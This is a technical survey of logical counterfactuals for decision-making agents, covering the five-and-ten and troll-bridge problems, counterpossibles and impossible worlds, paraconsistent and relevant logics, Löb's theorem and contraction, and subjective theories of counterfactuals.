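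Yudkowsky and Soares had already rejected a version of this idea, in which the agent asks what would happen if it used a different decision function. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has studied the agent's actual function, d. If the agent imagines replacing d only in itself, the prediction stays the same and the agent takes both boxes. To get the right answer, it must also imagine that everyone who predicts d makes predictions as if d behaved like the replacement. But that requires knowing what would happen if d had a different output, which is the question the agent was trying to avoid.

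Replacing a decision theory causes no such trouble when an outsider does it. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) measures a decision theory's performance by imagining an intervention, such as education, that makes a whole population follow it. People can learn a different theory, so supposing that they do creates no contradiction.

### Erasing what the agent knows about itself

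Chris Leong (2019), in *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, observes that a complete description of an agent and its environment allows only one action. To compare several consistent possibilities, we must forget part of that description. Functional decision theory keeps the function f and supposes that it outputs b when it really outputs a, which is inconsistent. Leong would instead look for another function that does output b, is otherwise similar to f, and can replace f in everything linked to f.

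To solve the five-and-ten problem this way, the agent forgets everything about itself except that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. Its expected payoff is 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p, which is highest when p is 0, so it takes the $10 without having to explore. It must even forget that it maximises utility, because a maximiser can only take the $10 and would have nothing to compare.

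An agent that forgets how it will choose later may be unable to evaluate its current options. Suppose that in a version of Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box is later offered a choice between $1,000 and $2,000, while an agent that takes both is offered a choice between nothing and $10 million. If the agent no longer knows that it will choose the larger sum, it can't determine what taking one box or both is worth. Leong's solution is to evaluate policies that cover the later choices too.

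In the comments on the post, a critic objected that forgetting has "so many free parameters" that it hardly simplifies the problem. A decision theorist can see what to erase in each example, but the agent can't, because it lacks that outside view. Leong replied that the proposal was at a very early stage, and that an account of what people implicitly assume when they analyse such problems by hand would still be valuable. On Leong's account, the chicken rule is a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten its choice.

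*Sketch validity criterion for logical counterfactuals* proposes a simpler test, under which a logical counterfactual is valid for an agent if it is consistent with what the agent knows. An agent that hasn't worked out its choice can therefore consider taking either bill. But once it has proved that it will take the $5, "I take the $10" is no longer valid, and the agent has to erase some of what it knows or stop comparing the two options.

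### Letting the source code vary

Taylor imagines a robot that reads its source code, A, and then takes action X. It later runs A and finds that A outputs X, as it must. Taylor argues that the robot can consider what would have happened if it had taken Y without imagining that A outputs Y. A robot that takes Y has a different policy, and so different source code, which means it would have read something other than A. What the robot sees therefore depends on its whole policy, including what it would do afterward.

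In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that supposes it takes the $10 also supposes that it has some other code, B. A proof that A outputs 5 doesn't contradict this, so nothing explodes and the agent expects 10. Taylor concludes that the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. (Taylor's post also offers a second alternative, which denies that there are facts about what would have happened.)

Abram Demski mainly objects to how much else might change along with the code. Taylor accepts that if the agent had different code, its programmers must have written something different, and that the difference goes back to other random events, initial conditions or even laws of physics. Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a left path, which always yields 10, and a right path, which yields 5. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine a universe that produced an agent that goes right despite this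 experience. Such a universe may be very unlike ours, and the right path might yield 100 there. An agent that therefore expected 100 would go right and get 5.

Demski adds that the agent may never learn to stop. He imagines alternative programs with a built-in exception, such as "go right if you have done so at most one time in ten". If some worlds containing such programs are very rich, going right looks attractive whenever the agent has gone left more than 90% of the time. He admits this argument is loose because Taylor hasn't specified a decision procedure.

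Taylor replied that if an agent goes right when left is obviously better, it is easier to believe that the agent isn't a perfect maximiser than that perfect maximisation leads to going right. But Taylor agreed that the imagined worlds might be strange in a way that causes problems, compared the case to the Smoking Lesion, and expected the approach to have much in common with evidential decision theory. The agent is again drawing conclusions about its origins from its action, which Pearl's cut prevents. Demski found the idea more plausible after the exchange but still expected it to fail in this way.

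Another reader pointed out that nothing determines which program B should be, and Taylor agreed. A third reader suggested the smallest change, a program exactly like A except that it outputs Y in this one situation. This keeps the rest of the world much as it is and avoids Demski's rich universes. But Taylor had already noted that inserting a special case into the code is a "stupid" way to arrive at an action, and a troll could punish an agent that crosses a bridge because of such a special case.

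## How do philosophers judge conditionals whose "if" part is impossible?

Having an agent imagine the program most like its own is similar to the possible-worlds account of counterfactuals, which Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1968 and David Lewis in 1973. On that account, **"if A were so, B would be so" is true when B holds in all the closest possible worlds where A holds.** A world is close if it resembles ours in the respects that matter in the conversation.

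Philosophers call a counterfactual with an impossible "if" part a counterpossible. The possible-worlds account makes all counterpossibles vacuously true, as it does the logical counterfactuals about A(), because there are no possible worlds where the "if" part is true.

In *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics*, Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of this result, derives it from two assumptions, without relying on the details of Stalnaker's and Lewis's theories. The first assumption is that the truth of a counterfactual depends only on which possible worlds make its "if" part true, and which of those also make its "then" part true. If the "if" part is impossible, no possible world makes it true, so counterpossibles are either all true or all false. The second assumption is that "if A were so, A would be so" is always true. This makes at least one counterpossible true, so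 all of them are true.

Lewis had a separate argument about conditionals whose "if" part is a contradiction. It relies on closure, the rule that if some statements would all be true if A were, then anything that follows logically from them would be true too. Let A be "it is raining and it isn't raining". If A were true, A would be true, and every statement follows from A by the principle of explosion. So, by closure, if A were true, every statement would be true.

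### Squaring the circle

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes repeatedly tried to square the circle, which means constructing a square with the same area as a given circle using only a ruler and compass. Mathematicians later proved this impossible. Nolan (1997), in *Impossible Worlds*, points out that sick children then living in the South American mountains would not have cared if Hobbes had managed it in secret. It seems just as clear that "if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, the sick children would have cared" is false. On the standard account, both conditionals are true.

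Nolan thinks people need to draw such distinctions in serious work. For example, set theorists disagree about whether a set can be a member of itself, and many of them think the correct answer is a necessary truth. If so, one side is defending something impossible. But both sides can work out what sets would be like if the other side were right, and neither thinks that 1 would then equal 2.

These examples rely on intuitions, which a defender of the standard account can dismiss. Jenny (2018), in *Counterpossibles in Science*, looks for stronger evidence in computability theory, which studies what algorithms can decide. No algorithm can decide any of these problems:

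- **The validity problem:** Is a given sentence of predicate logic logically valid?
- **The halting problem:** Will a given program eventually stop?
- **Arithmetical truth:** Is a given sentence of arithmetic true?

Suppose that a program could look up the right answer to any question about validity. It could use these answers to settle every question about halting, but not every question about arithmetical truth. Mathematicians therefore accept "if an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide the halting problem", but reject "if an algorithm could decide the validity problem, an algorithm could decide arithmetical truth".

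Jenny argues that both sentences are counterpossibles. Algorithms are abstract objects, so if there is no algorithm for the validity problem, there couldn't have been one. Yet textbooks use conditionals like these to introduce a branch of mathematics. In his 1958 textbook, Martin Davis asks, "If we could solve P, what else could we solve?" If all counterpossibles were true, the answer for any unsolvable problem would be "everything", and this branch would have nothing to study. Jenny thinks philosophers should give up the theory that all counterpossibles are true rather than accept this.

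A defender could reply that the textbooks are really about machines that can look up answers, and that such machines may be possible. Jenny answers that Hartley Rogers, in his textbook, uses an intuitive idea of one problem being reducible to another before he introduces such machines, and rejects a narrower definition because it doesn't fit that idea. This shows that mathematicians understand reducibility before they define it, but it is less clear that they have to suppose something impossible to understand it.

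Jenny also considers whether the sentences mean only that the "if" part can't be true without the "then" part. A conditional with that meaning stays true when one adds a condition to its "if" part. But "if an algorithm could decide the validity problem, arithmetical truth would still be undecidable" is true and becomes false if one adds "and arithmetical truth" after "the validity problem".

### Worlds where the impossible happens

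Most philosophers who think some counterpossibles are false keep the closest-world account and add impossible worlds to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) lists four definitions of these worlds. The broadest covers every way things could not have been, and the narrowest covers only worlds where some statement and its negation are both true.

Lewis rejected impossible worlds because he thought other possible worlds were as real as ours, so a world containing a swan that wasn't a swan would make a contradiction true. Most philosophers think of possible worlds as abstract descriptions, such as sets of sentences, and they can accept impossible worlds without assuming much more. A set of sentences can include "A() outputs 10" without A() outputting 10 anywhere.

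Nolan proposes that for every statement that can't be true, there is an impossible world where it is true. In one of these worlds, every statement is true. Another is just like ours except that Hobbes secretly squares the circle. The second world is much more like ours, and sick children in it don't care what Hobbes did. So it can be true that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children would not have cared, and false that they would have.

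Nolan also suggests that any possible world is closer to ours than any impossible one. He calls this the Strangeness of Impossibility Condition. If it holds, impossible worlds make no difference to a counterfactual with a possible "if" part, because the closest worlds where that part is true are all possible.

Nolan offers the condition as a conjecture and suspects that it has exceptions. Suppose that mathematicians switched to intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every statement is either true or false, and that this led to great discoveries they couldn't otherwise have made. Someone who now thinks intuitionistic logic is necessarily incorrect might still be tempted to say that it would be correct in that case. The condition implies that it would not be, because there is a possible world where the mathematicians make their discoveries and the logic is still incorrect.

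Philosophers also disagree about what logic, if any, impossible worlds obey. According to *In Between Impossible Worlds* (2024), some think that each of these worlds obeys some non-classical logic, and others allow worlds that obey none. The paper finds problems with both views and proposes a third.

### Which inferences stop working

In *Williamson on Counterpossibles*, Berto, French and colleagues (2017) give a simple formal version of the account. In possible worlds, "and", "or" and "not" work as usual. In impossible worlds, the model assigns each sentence a truth value directly, so "A and B" can be true where A is false. An argument is valid if it never leads from truth to falsehood in a possible world. This leaves classical logic intact except for counterfactuals.

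The main loss is closure. Nolan gives this example:

1. If the only two facts were that there is a red rose and that there is a red apple, there would be a red rose.
2. If those were the only two facts, there would be a red apple.
3. So if those were the only two facts, some flower would be the same colour as some fruit.

Lines 1 and 2 seem true. Line 3 seems false, because the flower's matching the fruit would be a third fact. But line 3 would follow from lines 1 and 2 by closure, so closure must be rejected.

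We also can't infer "if A were true, B would be true" from the fact that A can't be true without B. But modus ponens still holds. If A is true, and B would be true if A were, then B is true, because no world is closer to ours than our own.

Nolan thinks it is wrong to handle impossible suppositions by weakening logic so that contradictions no longer imply everything. We can suppose that any given law of logic fails, even one that weak logics keep, such as the rule that "A and B" implies A. A logic that applied to everything we can suppose would therefore have almost no laws.

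### A fallible habit

Williamson agrees that "the sick children would have cared" sounds false, but he thinks it is true. He says we usually judge "if A were so, B would be so" by supposing A and asking whether B then seems right. We imagine Hobbes doing geometry in his room and see that the children know nothing about it, so we accept that they wouldn't have cared and reject the claim that they would have. This method works when the supposition is possible. When it is impossible, on his view, both claims are true and we wrongly reject one of them. We don't notice the mistake because we never ask whether Hobbes could have succeeded.

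He compares this to the sentence "every dolphin in Oxford has arms and legs", which sounds false but is vacuously true if there are no dolphins in Oxford. Logicians have learned to overrule their first impression of such sentences.

Williamson's best evidence comes from proofs by contradiction. Suppose that p is the largest prime, and let p! be the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to p. Then p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it and there are no larger primes. It would also not be prime, because it is larger than p, the largest prime. Mathematicians accept both conditionals, although the habit would make them reject one. An opponent who uses impossible worlds to stop a supposition from leading to absurdity seems to block the proof as well.

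Berto and colleagues reply that the context determines which facts we hold fixed. In a proof we hold the rules of arithmetic fixed, so both conditionals are true. In a discussion of whether numbers come to an end, we might not assume that every number has a successor. Williamson anticipated this reply and objected that one could use it to reject almost any deductive argument, and that people who follow the proof don't notice any change of context, even when the proof reaches an explicit contradiction.

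The two sides also disagree about a simple sum. Somebody is asked for 5 + 7 and answers 11. It seems that this answer would still have been wrong if 5 + 7 were 13. Williamson argues that if 5 + 7 were 13, then 5 + 6 would be 12, and eleven more steps of this kind would make 0 equal to 1, so somebody who gave 0 right answers would have given 1. Berto and colleagues reply that Williamson keeps the rules for subtraction fixed, and that supposing 5 + 7 = 13 gives us a reason not to. They seem to be right about this case, but their reply doesn't tell us in general which rules to keep.

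They also test Williamson's account of the habit. If we reject a counterpossible only because we have accepted its opposite, we should never accept both or reject both. But people seem to do each of these:

- "If it were raining and not raining, it would be raining" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be raining" both sound true.
- "If it were raining and not raining, it would be Tuesday" and "if it were raining and not raining, it would not be Tuesday" both sound false.

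Williamson uses pairs like the first to show that the habit can't be completely reliable on any view. The second pair is harder for him to explain, because people accept neither sentence, so they can't be rejecting one because they accept the other.

Philosophers also disagree about whether two names for the same thing can always be swapped in a counterfactual. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both the planet Venus. If a rocket would have hit Hesperus had it stayed on course, it would also have hit Phosphorus, so we should be able to swap the names. But "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Hesperus would not have been Phosphorus" is true, and changing the second "Hesperus" to "Phosphorus" gives "if Hesperus had not been Phosphorus, Phosphorus would not have been Phosphorus", which Berto and colleagues consider false. Williamson finds it implausible that a conditional about planets should depend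 on their names only when its "if" part is impossible. Berto and colleagues think we should expect this. The rocket could have stayed on course, so Nolan's condition limits us to possible worlds, where the two names always refer to the same planet and can be swapped safely.

Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson's Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, casts doubt on Williamson's explanation without rejecting his conclusion. Torza starts from another of Williamson's claims, that a statement is necessary if it would be true whatever else were true. To test whether "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary, we would have to consider every supposition, including "Hesperus is not Phosphorus". Under that supposition, the habit makes us accept that they are different and reject that they are the same. We would therefore conclude that "Hesperus is Phosphorus" isn't necessary, and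 by the same reasoning that nothing is, but people do judge some truths to be necessary.

Torza blames the assumption that we refuse to accept two incompatible statements together, whatever we are supposing. Asked to suppose that a figure is a round square, we accept both that it is round and that it is square. Torza suggests that we reject incompatible pairs only when the supposition is consistent. If so, this habit does not lead us to reject true counterpossibles, even if all counterpossibles are true. But people do reject the sentence about the sick children, and if it is true, their mistake needs a new explanation.

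### The closest world where A() outputs 10

If Williamson is right, every counterfactual about A() producing the output it doesn't actually produce is true, so an agent can't choose between the two bills by checking which counterfactuals are true. Impossible worlds avoid this problem by letting some of these counterfactuals be false. In one such world, A() outputs 10, U() has its usual text, and U() returns 10. In another, A() outputs 10 and U() returns 0 for no reason. If the first world is closer to the actual world than any where U() returns something else, "if I took the $10, I would get $10" is true and "if I took the $10, I would get $0" is false. A proof that A() outputs 5 doesn't change this, because what PA proves doesn't have to hold in an impossible world.

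But it isn't obvious which world is closest. Suppose the agent actually takes the $5, so U() returns 5. In a third impossible world, A() outputs 10 and U() still returns 5. Only one program's output differs in this world, whereas two differ in the world with the correct payoff. If we measured closeness by counting changed outputs, the agent would conclude that both bills are worth $5. To get the right answer, we have to give more weight to preserving the connection between the programs than the output of U(). That priority is sensible, but it doesn't follow from the closest-world account.

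The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls specifying how to order impossible worlds by closeness "far from straightforward". Williamson discusses a proposal by Berit Brogaard and Joe Salerno, under which an impossible world is closer if it contains fewer sentences that conflict with the relevant background facts. If two worlds tie, the closer one is the one that preserves more of the implications a speaker could work out without observation. Williamson doubts that counting sentences gives a useful measure, especially when both worlds contain infinitely many. The proposal also relies on conversational context for the background facts, which an agent working alone doesn't have.

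Swapping two names for the same number can also cause trouble. Suppose A() outputs 5, so "A()" and "5" refer to the same number. If the agent could always swap such names, it could go from "if A() were 10, A() would be 10" to "if A() were 10, 5 would be 10", which is absurd. But when it plays against a copy of itself, B(), it needs to infer "if A() were 10, B() would be 10", which also swaps two names for the same number. Without a general rule for swapping names, the agent needs some other way to tell a copy from the numeral 5, or from an unrelated program that happens to output 5.

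Under Nolan's condition, it matters exactly what the agent supposes. Its arm could pick up the $10 because a cosmic ray damaged its computer, and all the possible worlds where this happens are closer than any world where A() outputs 10. An agent that asks what would happen if its arm picked up the $10 must therefore consider a malfunction, and may expect to need repairs. It has to ask instead what would happen if A() output 10.

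Even if the right counterfactual is true, the agent has to find that out. It can prove "if A() = 10 then U() = 10" from the text of U(), but if it reasons with impossible worlds, it can't infer a counterfactual from a provable conditional. The agent has to give up this inference because the inference would also let it derive counterfactuals from spurious proofs.

People judge conditionals without such a rule, by supposing that the "if" part is true and seeing what seems to follow. Williamson thinks that when the supposition is impossible, people accept whichever of the contradictory conclusions they reach first, and that believers in impossible worlds mistake this conclusion for what happens in the closest world. For example, "if 289 were divisible by 3, 290 would be too" sounds false, because the number after a multiple of 3 is never a multiple of 3. But a longer argument, which most people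 never reach, supports the conditional. We know that 288 is divisible by 3. If 289 were too, their difference, 1, would also be divisible by 3, and so would 289 + 1. A program that worked in the same way would accept the first payoff it derived for the $10, so its choice could again depend on its search order.

Jenny avoids this difficulty for counterfactuals about computability, because the mathematics determines the ordering of worlds once one chooses suitable ones. Mathematicians have already worked out which problems a solution to the validity problem would solve. An agent would need a similar theory of which programs' outputs depend on its own output. Yudkowsky and Soares lack such a theory and ask somebody to supply a logical graph.

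## Can logic be weakened so that a contradiction does not spread?

Impossible worlds leave classical logic intact for everything except counterfactuals. Some logicians instead change the logic itself. In a paraconsistent logic, a contradiction doesn't imply every statement, so an agent could prove that A() outputs 5 and suppose that it outputs 10 without being able to derive everything.

It isn't enough to strike explosion from the list of rules, because it follows from other rules. The derivation goes from A to "A or B", then uses not-A to reach B. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* explains, anyone who keeps the first step has to reject the second, disjunctive syllogism. The main families of logics in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* all restrict the second step, but for different reasons:

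- **Discussive logic** treats statements as contributions by different speakers. If one speaker says "A or B" and another says "not-A", nobody may combine the two to get B.
- **Adaptive logics** allow the step until a contradiction about A turns up. The reasoner then withdraws every conclusion that depended on it. (An agent with a deadline might act before that happens.)
- **Logics of formal inconsistency** allow the step only with an extra premise that A is consistent.
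- **Many-valued logics** let A be both true and false. "A or B" and "not-A" can then both hold without B.
- **Relevant logics** require a connection between premises and conclusion, and A and not-A have no connection with an arbitrary B.

### True, false and both

The Logic of Paradox (LP), which the philosopher Graham Priest published in 1979, is the easiest of these to calculate with. A statement can be true only (t), false only (f), or both (b). "Not" swaps t and f and leaves b unchanged. If we rank the values t, b, f from best to worst, "A and B" takes the worse of its two values and "A or B" takes the better. "If A then B" means "not-A or B", as in classical logic.

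| A | B | not-A | A and B | A or B | if A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t | t | f | t | t | t |
| t | b | f | b | t | b |
| t | f | f | f | t | f |
| b | t | b | b | t | t |
| b | b | b | b | b | b |
| **b** | **f** | **b** | **f** | **b** | **b** |
| f | t | t | f | t | t |
| f | b | t | f | b | t |
| f | f | t | f | f | t |

A statement holds if its value is t or b, and an argument is valid if its conclusion holds whenever all its premises do. In the row in bold, A and not-A both hold but B doesn't, so explosion is invalid. "A or B" also holds in that row, so the invalid step in the derivation is disjunctive syllogism, which infers B from "A or B" and not-A.

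All of this is standard, but the application to the two bills is new here. Suppose the agent has proved that A() outputs 5 and now assumes that A() = 10. We can give "A() = 10" the value b and "U() = 0" the value f, so the absurd payoff no longer follows.

The right payoff doesn't follow either. The agent knows from the text of U() that if A() = 10 then U() = 10. But if "A() = 10" is b and "U() = 10" is f, this conditional is b, so the supposition and the conditional both hold while the conclusion fails. Modus ponens is therefore invalid in LP. The agent's knowledge of U() consists of conditionals like this one, so it can't work out what the $10 is worth.

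LP also doesn't help an agent that searches for conditionals. In LP, "If A() = 10 then U() = 0" still means "A() ≠ 10 or U() = 0", which follows from A() ≠ 10 in one valid step.

### A stricter "if"

Relevant logics add a separate implication, written →, which obeys modus ponens and doesn't mean "not-A or B". A → B can't follow from not-A alone. If it did, explosion would return, because not-A would give us A → B for any B, and A would then give us B.

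On one standard account, A → B is true in an ordinary world exactly when B is true in every world where A is true, including the impossible ones. One impossible world where A() outputs 10 and U() doesn't return 0 is therefore enough to make "A() = 10 → U() = 0" false, regardless of which impossible world is closest.

This removes the vacuous step from the five-and-ten proof. The inference in line 3 from A() ≠ 10 to "if A() = 10 then U() = 0" is now invalid. Line 4 also needs repair, because it makes a statement the agent has already proved conditional on A() = 5, which is unrelated to that statement. The agent can still get A() = 10 → U() = 10 from the text of U() and use modus ponens to derive the right payoff.

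However, line 3 can still be derived another way, which we also work out here. Suppose the theory keeps two ordinary rules of arithmetic: equals can replace equals, and subtracting 1 from each of two equal numbers gives equal results.

1. Suppose A() = 5. Then U() = 5.
2. Suppose also that A() = 10. Then U() = 10.
3. U() equals both numbers, so 5 = 10.
4. Subtract 1 from each side five times. Then 0 = 5.
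5. U() = 5 and 5 = 0, so U() = 0.

The derivation uses both suppositions, so a relevant logician has no reason to object. The result is "if A() = 5 then, if A() = 10, U() = 0", which is line 3. The contradiction spreads less than in classical logic. For example, it doesn't imply that U() = 3, because adding and subtracting fives never turns 10 into 3. But it still implies that U() = 0, the payoff that makes the agent refuse the $10.

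I would not conclude that the whole proof survives, since that depends on the details of the relevant arithmetic.

But an agent that has proved A() = 5 by any method can use line 3 to prove that the $10 is worth nothing.

### The bridge without vacuous steps

The two proofs that the troll will blow up the bridge also contain steps that a relevant logician would question. The proof for the agent with four questions uses vacuous truth once. The probabilistic proof uses disjunctive syllogism to conclude that the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

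Neither step is essential. Take a simpler agent, much like the one in Eisenstat's original example, that crosses if its theory proves that crossing yields 10 and otherwise stays. Let P be "the agent crosses → it gets −10". The following version of the proof is new here:

1. Suppose the theory proves P.
2. Suppose the agent crosses. Then the theory proves that crossing yields 10, since the agent crosses only after finding such a proof.
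3. The theory therefore proves that crossing yields both 10 and −10, and so that the agent doesn't cross.
4. The theory also proves that the agent crosses, because it can check that the search succeeded.
5. The theory is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.
6. So if the theory proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the theory proves P.

Line 3 is a proof by contradiction, which relevant implication can support, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. No line uses vacuous truth or disjunctive syllogism, and the argument needs both suppositions. Relevant implication alone therefore doesn't make the agent cross the bridge. The step left to block is Löb's theorem.

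### Using an assumption twice

The proof of Löb's theorem depends on contraction, the rule that lets us go from "P implies that P implies Q" to "P implies Q". In effect, contraction lets a reasoner use an assumption twice. In an essay in *Inference* (2021), Priest identifies the step that uses it. The proof uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "if S is provable, then P". Partway through, it establishes □S → (□S → □P), where □ means "it is provable that", and contraction shortens this to □S → □P. Without contraction, the proof stops at the longer formula. Curry's paradox, which can be used to "prove" that Santa Claus exists, relies on the same rule.

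In *Some abstract versions of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem based on non-classical logics*, Beklemishev and Shamkanov (2016) show that Gödel's argument needs contraction only for statements that begin with □. They also build a small logic without contraction that has self-referential sentences and satisfies the three provability conditions. In this logic, Löb's theorem fails, and a sentence equivalent to its own provability is not provable. Relevant logics usually keep contraction, so they don't block the argument about the bridge in this way.

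Dropping contraction has a price. Priest suspects that many standard results about numbers would become unprovable. It may also be hard to keep contraction out:

- Beklemishev and Shamkanov mention a version of Peano Arithmetic that lacks the general rule but still allows contraction for statements that begin with □, which is all that the proof of Löb's theorem needs.
- In the contraction-free set theory that Vyacheslav Grishin studied, adding the axiom that sets with the same members are identical makes contraction provable again.
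- Restall, in *How to be really contraction free*, points out that a theory of truth or sets can still collapse if its language can express some other implication that obeys contraction.

Dropping contraction also creates a problem for an agent with copies, though no source discusses it. In Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem, U() runs A() once to fill the boxes and again to see which boxes the agent takes. To work out what one box is worth, the agent has to use the supposition "A() = 1" twice. Without contraction, it may only be able to prove "if A() = 1 then, if A() = 1, the payoff is $1,000,000". A designer could allow contraction for equations, but would then have to check that this didn't restore Löb's theorem.

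Priest would rather give up modus ponens. He describes theories of arithmetic, based on a paraconsistent logic, that prove every truth about the natural numbers and every statement of the form □P → P. They also prove some contradictions, but not every statement, and the proof of Löb's theorem fails in them. A letter to the editors of *Inference* objects that Priest's case depends on a result whose proof uses modus ponens. The letter adds that nobody could reason inside such a theory line by line, as mathematicians do.

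These theories wouldn't help the agent anyway, because they prove every truth of arithmetic, including every vacuously true conditional about the bill the agent doesn't take.

### Keeping only some beliefs

Another approach keeps classical logic and removes some beliefs instead. In 1970, Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor proposed reasoning from maximally consistent subsets of one's premises, meaning consistent subsets to which no other premise can be added without a contradiction. *Causality in concurrent systems* (Crafa and Russo, 2013) describes Rescher's later use of this idea for counterfactuals. We add the supposition to our beliefs, discard enough beliefs to restore consistency, and see what follows from what remains.

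Rescher ranks beliefs to decide which to discard. He discards particular facts first, then laws, then beliefs about what exists, and finally beliefs about meaning. Suppose a rubber band were made of copper. We believe that this band doesn't conduct electricity and that copper things do. The second belief is a law, so we keep it, discard the first, and conclude that the band would conduct.

The ranking also works for the two bills if we treat the text of U() as a law. When the agent supposes that A() = 10, it discards "A() = 5". The text of U() then contradicts the particular fact that U() = 5, so the agent discards that fact too and concludes that U() = 10. It never derives 5 = 10, because it never holds "A() = 5" and "A() = 10" together.

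The method gives no single answer when the competing beliefs have the same rank. Suppose Napoleon had been Julius Caesar. Caesar was dead by 100 CE, and Napoleon was alive in 1800. We can keep the first fact and conclude that Napoleon would have been dead by 100 CE, or keep the second and conclude that Caesar would have been alive in 1800. Rescher accepts only what follows from every eligible subset of the beliefs, so here he accepts only that at least one of these conclusions would have been true.

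An agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against its copy faces the same difficulty. Suppose both programs defect and get 1 each, and the agent considers cooperating. "My program outputs 'defect'" isn't an isolated fact that it can discard, because it follows from the program's text and the laws of arithmetic. The agent has two obvious options:

- It can discard its belief about which program it runs. The copy still runs the old program and defects, so the agent expects 0 from cooperating.
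- It can discard the mathematical fact that this program outputs "defect". The copy then cooperates too, so the agent expects 2.

The choice of subset therefore determines whether cooperating looks worse or better than defecting. If the agent accepts only what follows from each subset, it learns that cooperating yields 0 or 2, which isn't enough to decide what to do.

Bryson Brown and Priest developed a related method, called "chunk and permeate", to explain how early calculus worked. To find the slope of x², mathematicians took a tiny number h, calculated ((x + h)² − x²)/h = 2x + h, and then dropped the h to get 2x. They needed h to be nonzero when they divided by it and zero when they dropped it. Brown and Priest put these two assumptions in separate chunks and let only certain results pass between them. An agent could likewise keep "A() = 5" in one chunk and reason about "A() = 10" in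 another, with only the text of U() passing between them. But someone has to decide what may pass between the chunks, and when there are copies of the agent, that is as hard as drawing the logical graph that functional decision theory requires.

### Beliefs that don't look at themselves

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) removes a different part of the proof of Löb's theorem. Logicians often describe belief with the same kind of rules as provability, reading □P as "the agent believes P". In the usual logic of belief, an agent never believes a contradiction. It also has positive introspection, meaning that if it believes P, it believes that it believes P. This corresponds to the provability condition □P → □□P.

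If such an agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs, Löb's theorem applies to it. The agent believes that it doesn't believe any contradiction. It therefore believes, vacuously, that if it believed a given contradiction, the contradiction would be true. By Löb's theorem, it then believes the contradiction.

Ahrenbach replaces positive introspection with the weaker condition that if the agent believes P, it doesn't believe that it fails to know P. A second version requires only that, if the agent believes P, it doesn't know that it fails to know P. Under either condition, the usual proof of Löb's theorem no longer works for belief. Ahrenbach also gives a model in which the theorem fails, but the model contains no self-referential sentence, so it doesn't show what happens once the agent can consider one.

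Knowledge is a more serious problem, because in both versions whatever the agent knows is true and the agent knows every theorem. Consider the sentence "the agent doesn't know this sentence". If the agent knew it, it would be true, and the agent wouldn't know it. So the agent doesn't know it. But that is what the sentence states, so we have proved the sentence, and the agent therefore knows it. Priest gives this argument for provability, and the application to Ahrenbach's axioms is this report's own. The argument doesn't use positive introspection, so dropping that rule doesn't prevent the contradiction. It doesn't apply to the rules for belief, because beliefs can be false.

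A proof-based agent can't use Ahrenbach's repair, since □P → □□P is a fact about checking proofs that a designer can't switch off. An agent with some other kind of belief could use it, which would block one way of coming to believe that it will take the $5. But its conditionals would still be classical, so if it came to believe this in any other way, perhaps by noticing its own habits, it would again believe that the $10 is worth nothing.

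## Must an agent's counterfactual expectations equal its conditional ones?

A weaker logic doesn't help an agent that still estimates each action's payoff from what it could infer on learning that it was taking that action. The agent could instead keep classical logic and estimate payoffs some other way. It would then have a conditional expectation for each action, which treats the action as evidence, and a separate counterfactual expectation, which it uses to choose. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski argues that the two expectations should agree in real situations, but that the agent shouldn't calculate the counterfactual one from the conditional one.

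### Supposing as learning

Demski uses the name "inferential theory" for the view that we should reason about the consequences of an action exactly as we reason about new information. A Bayesian agent updates its beliefs as if it had seen itself act, and a proof-based agent adds the action to its axioms and derives what follows. The theory is attractive because it uses the same account for learning from evidence and for choosing actions, so it needs no special account of counterfactuals.

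Ordinary language treats learning and counterfactual supposition differently. Taylor gives a standard example in the comments on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*. If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, somebody else did, because Kennedy is dead. But it doesn't follow that if Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, somebody else would have.

Under the inferential theory, the agent refuses to cross the troll's bridge. Suppose the agent has proved that if it crosses, its utility is −10. If it then adds "I cross" to its beliefs, it has to conclude by modus ponens that its utility is −10. A proof that crossing is bad would therefore always keep it off the bridge, and by Löb's theorem this is enough for such a proof to exist. Demski expects almost any version of the theory to fail in this way.

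### Beliefs bound by a few axioms

Eisenstat preferred a much less demanding theory, the subjective theory of counterfactuals. Demski compares it to probability theory, which requires beliefs to be consistent, so that the probabilities of rain and no rain add up to 1, but doesn't determine how likely rain is. On the subjective theory, there is likewise no correct procedure for working out what would happen if A() output 10. Many answers are rational, and the theorist's job is to find the few axioms that rule out irrational ones.

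Write C(A|B) for "if B were so, A would be so". The basic axiom is:

**If C(A|B) and B are both true, then A is true.**

Let B be "the agent takes the $10" and A be "the agent gets nothing". An agent that believes C(A|B) can test this belief by taking the $10. If it gets $10, the axiom shows that C(A|B) was false. But the axiom has no consequences for an action the agent doesn't take, so an agent that always takes the $5 can keep believing that taking the $10 would get it nothing.

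Demski describes an agent that relies on this axiom and perhaps a few other weak ones. It has no chicken rule and never explores at random. It always takes the action with the best counterfactual expectation, which can include the value of what it would learn. It might therefore try the $10 once to improve its later choices. Unlike an agent forced to explore, it would never press a button it suspected would destroy the world.

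This agent can cross the bridge, because a proof that crossing yields −10 doesn't determine its counterfactual expectation for crossing.

Taylor describes a related view, counterfactual nonrealism, which holds that there are only the actions the agent takes and the observations it makes, and no fact about what would have happened if it had acted differently. While the agent is still unsure what it will do, it can work out what must follow if it takes each action, and choose the one with the highest guaranteed utility. Once it knows its choice, every conditional about the other actions is vacuously true.

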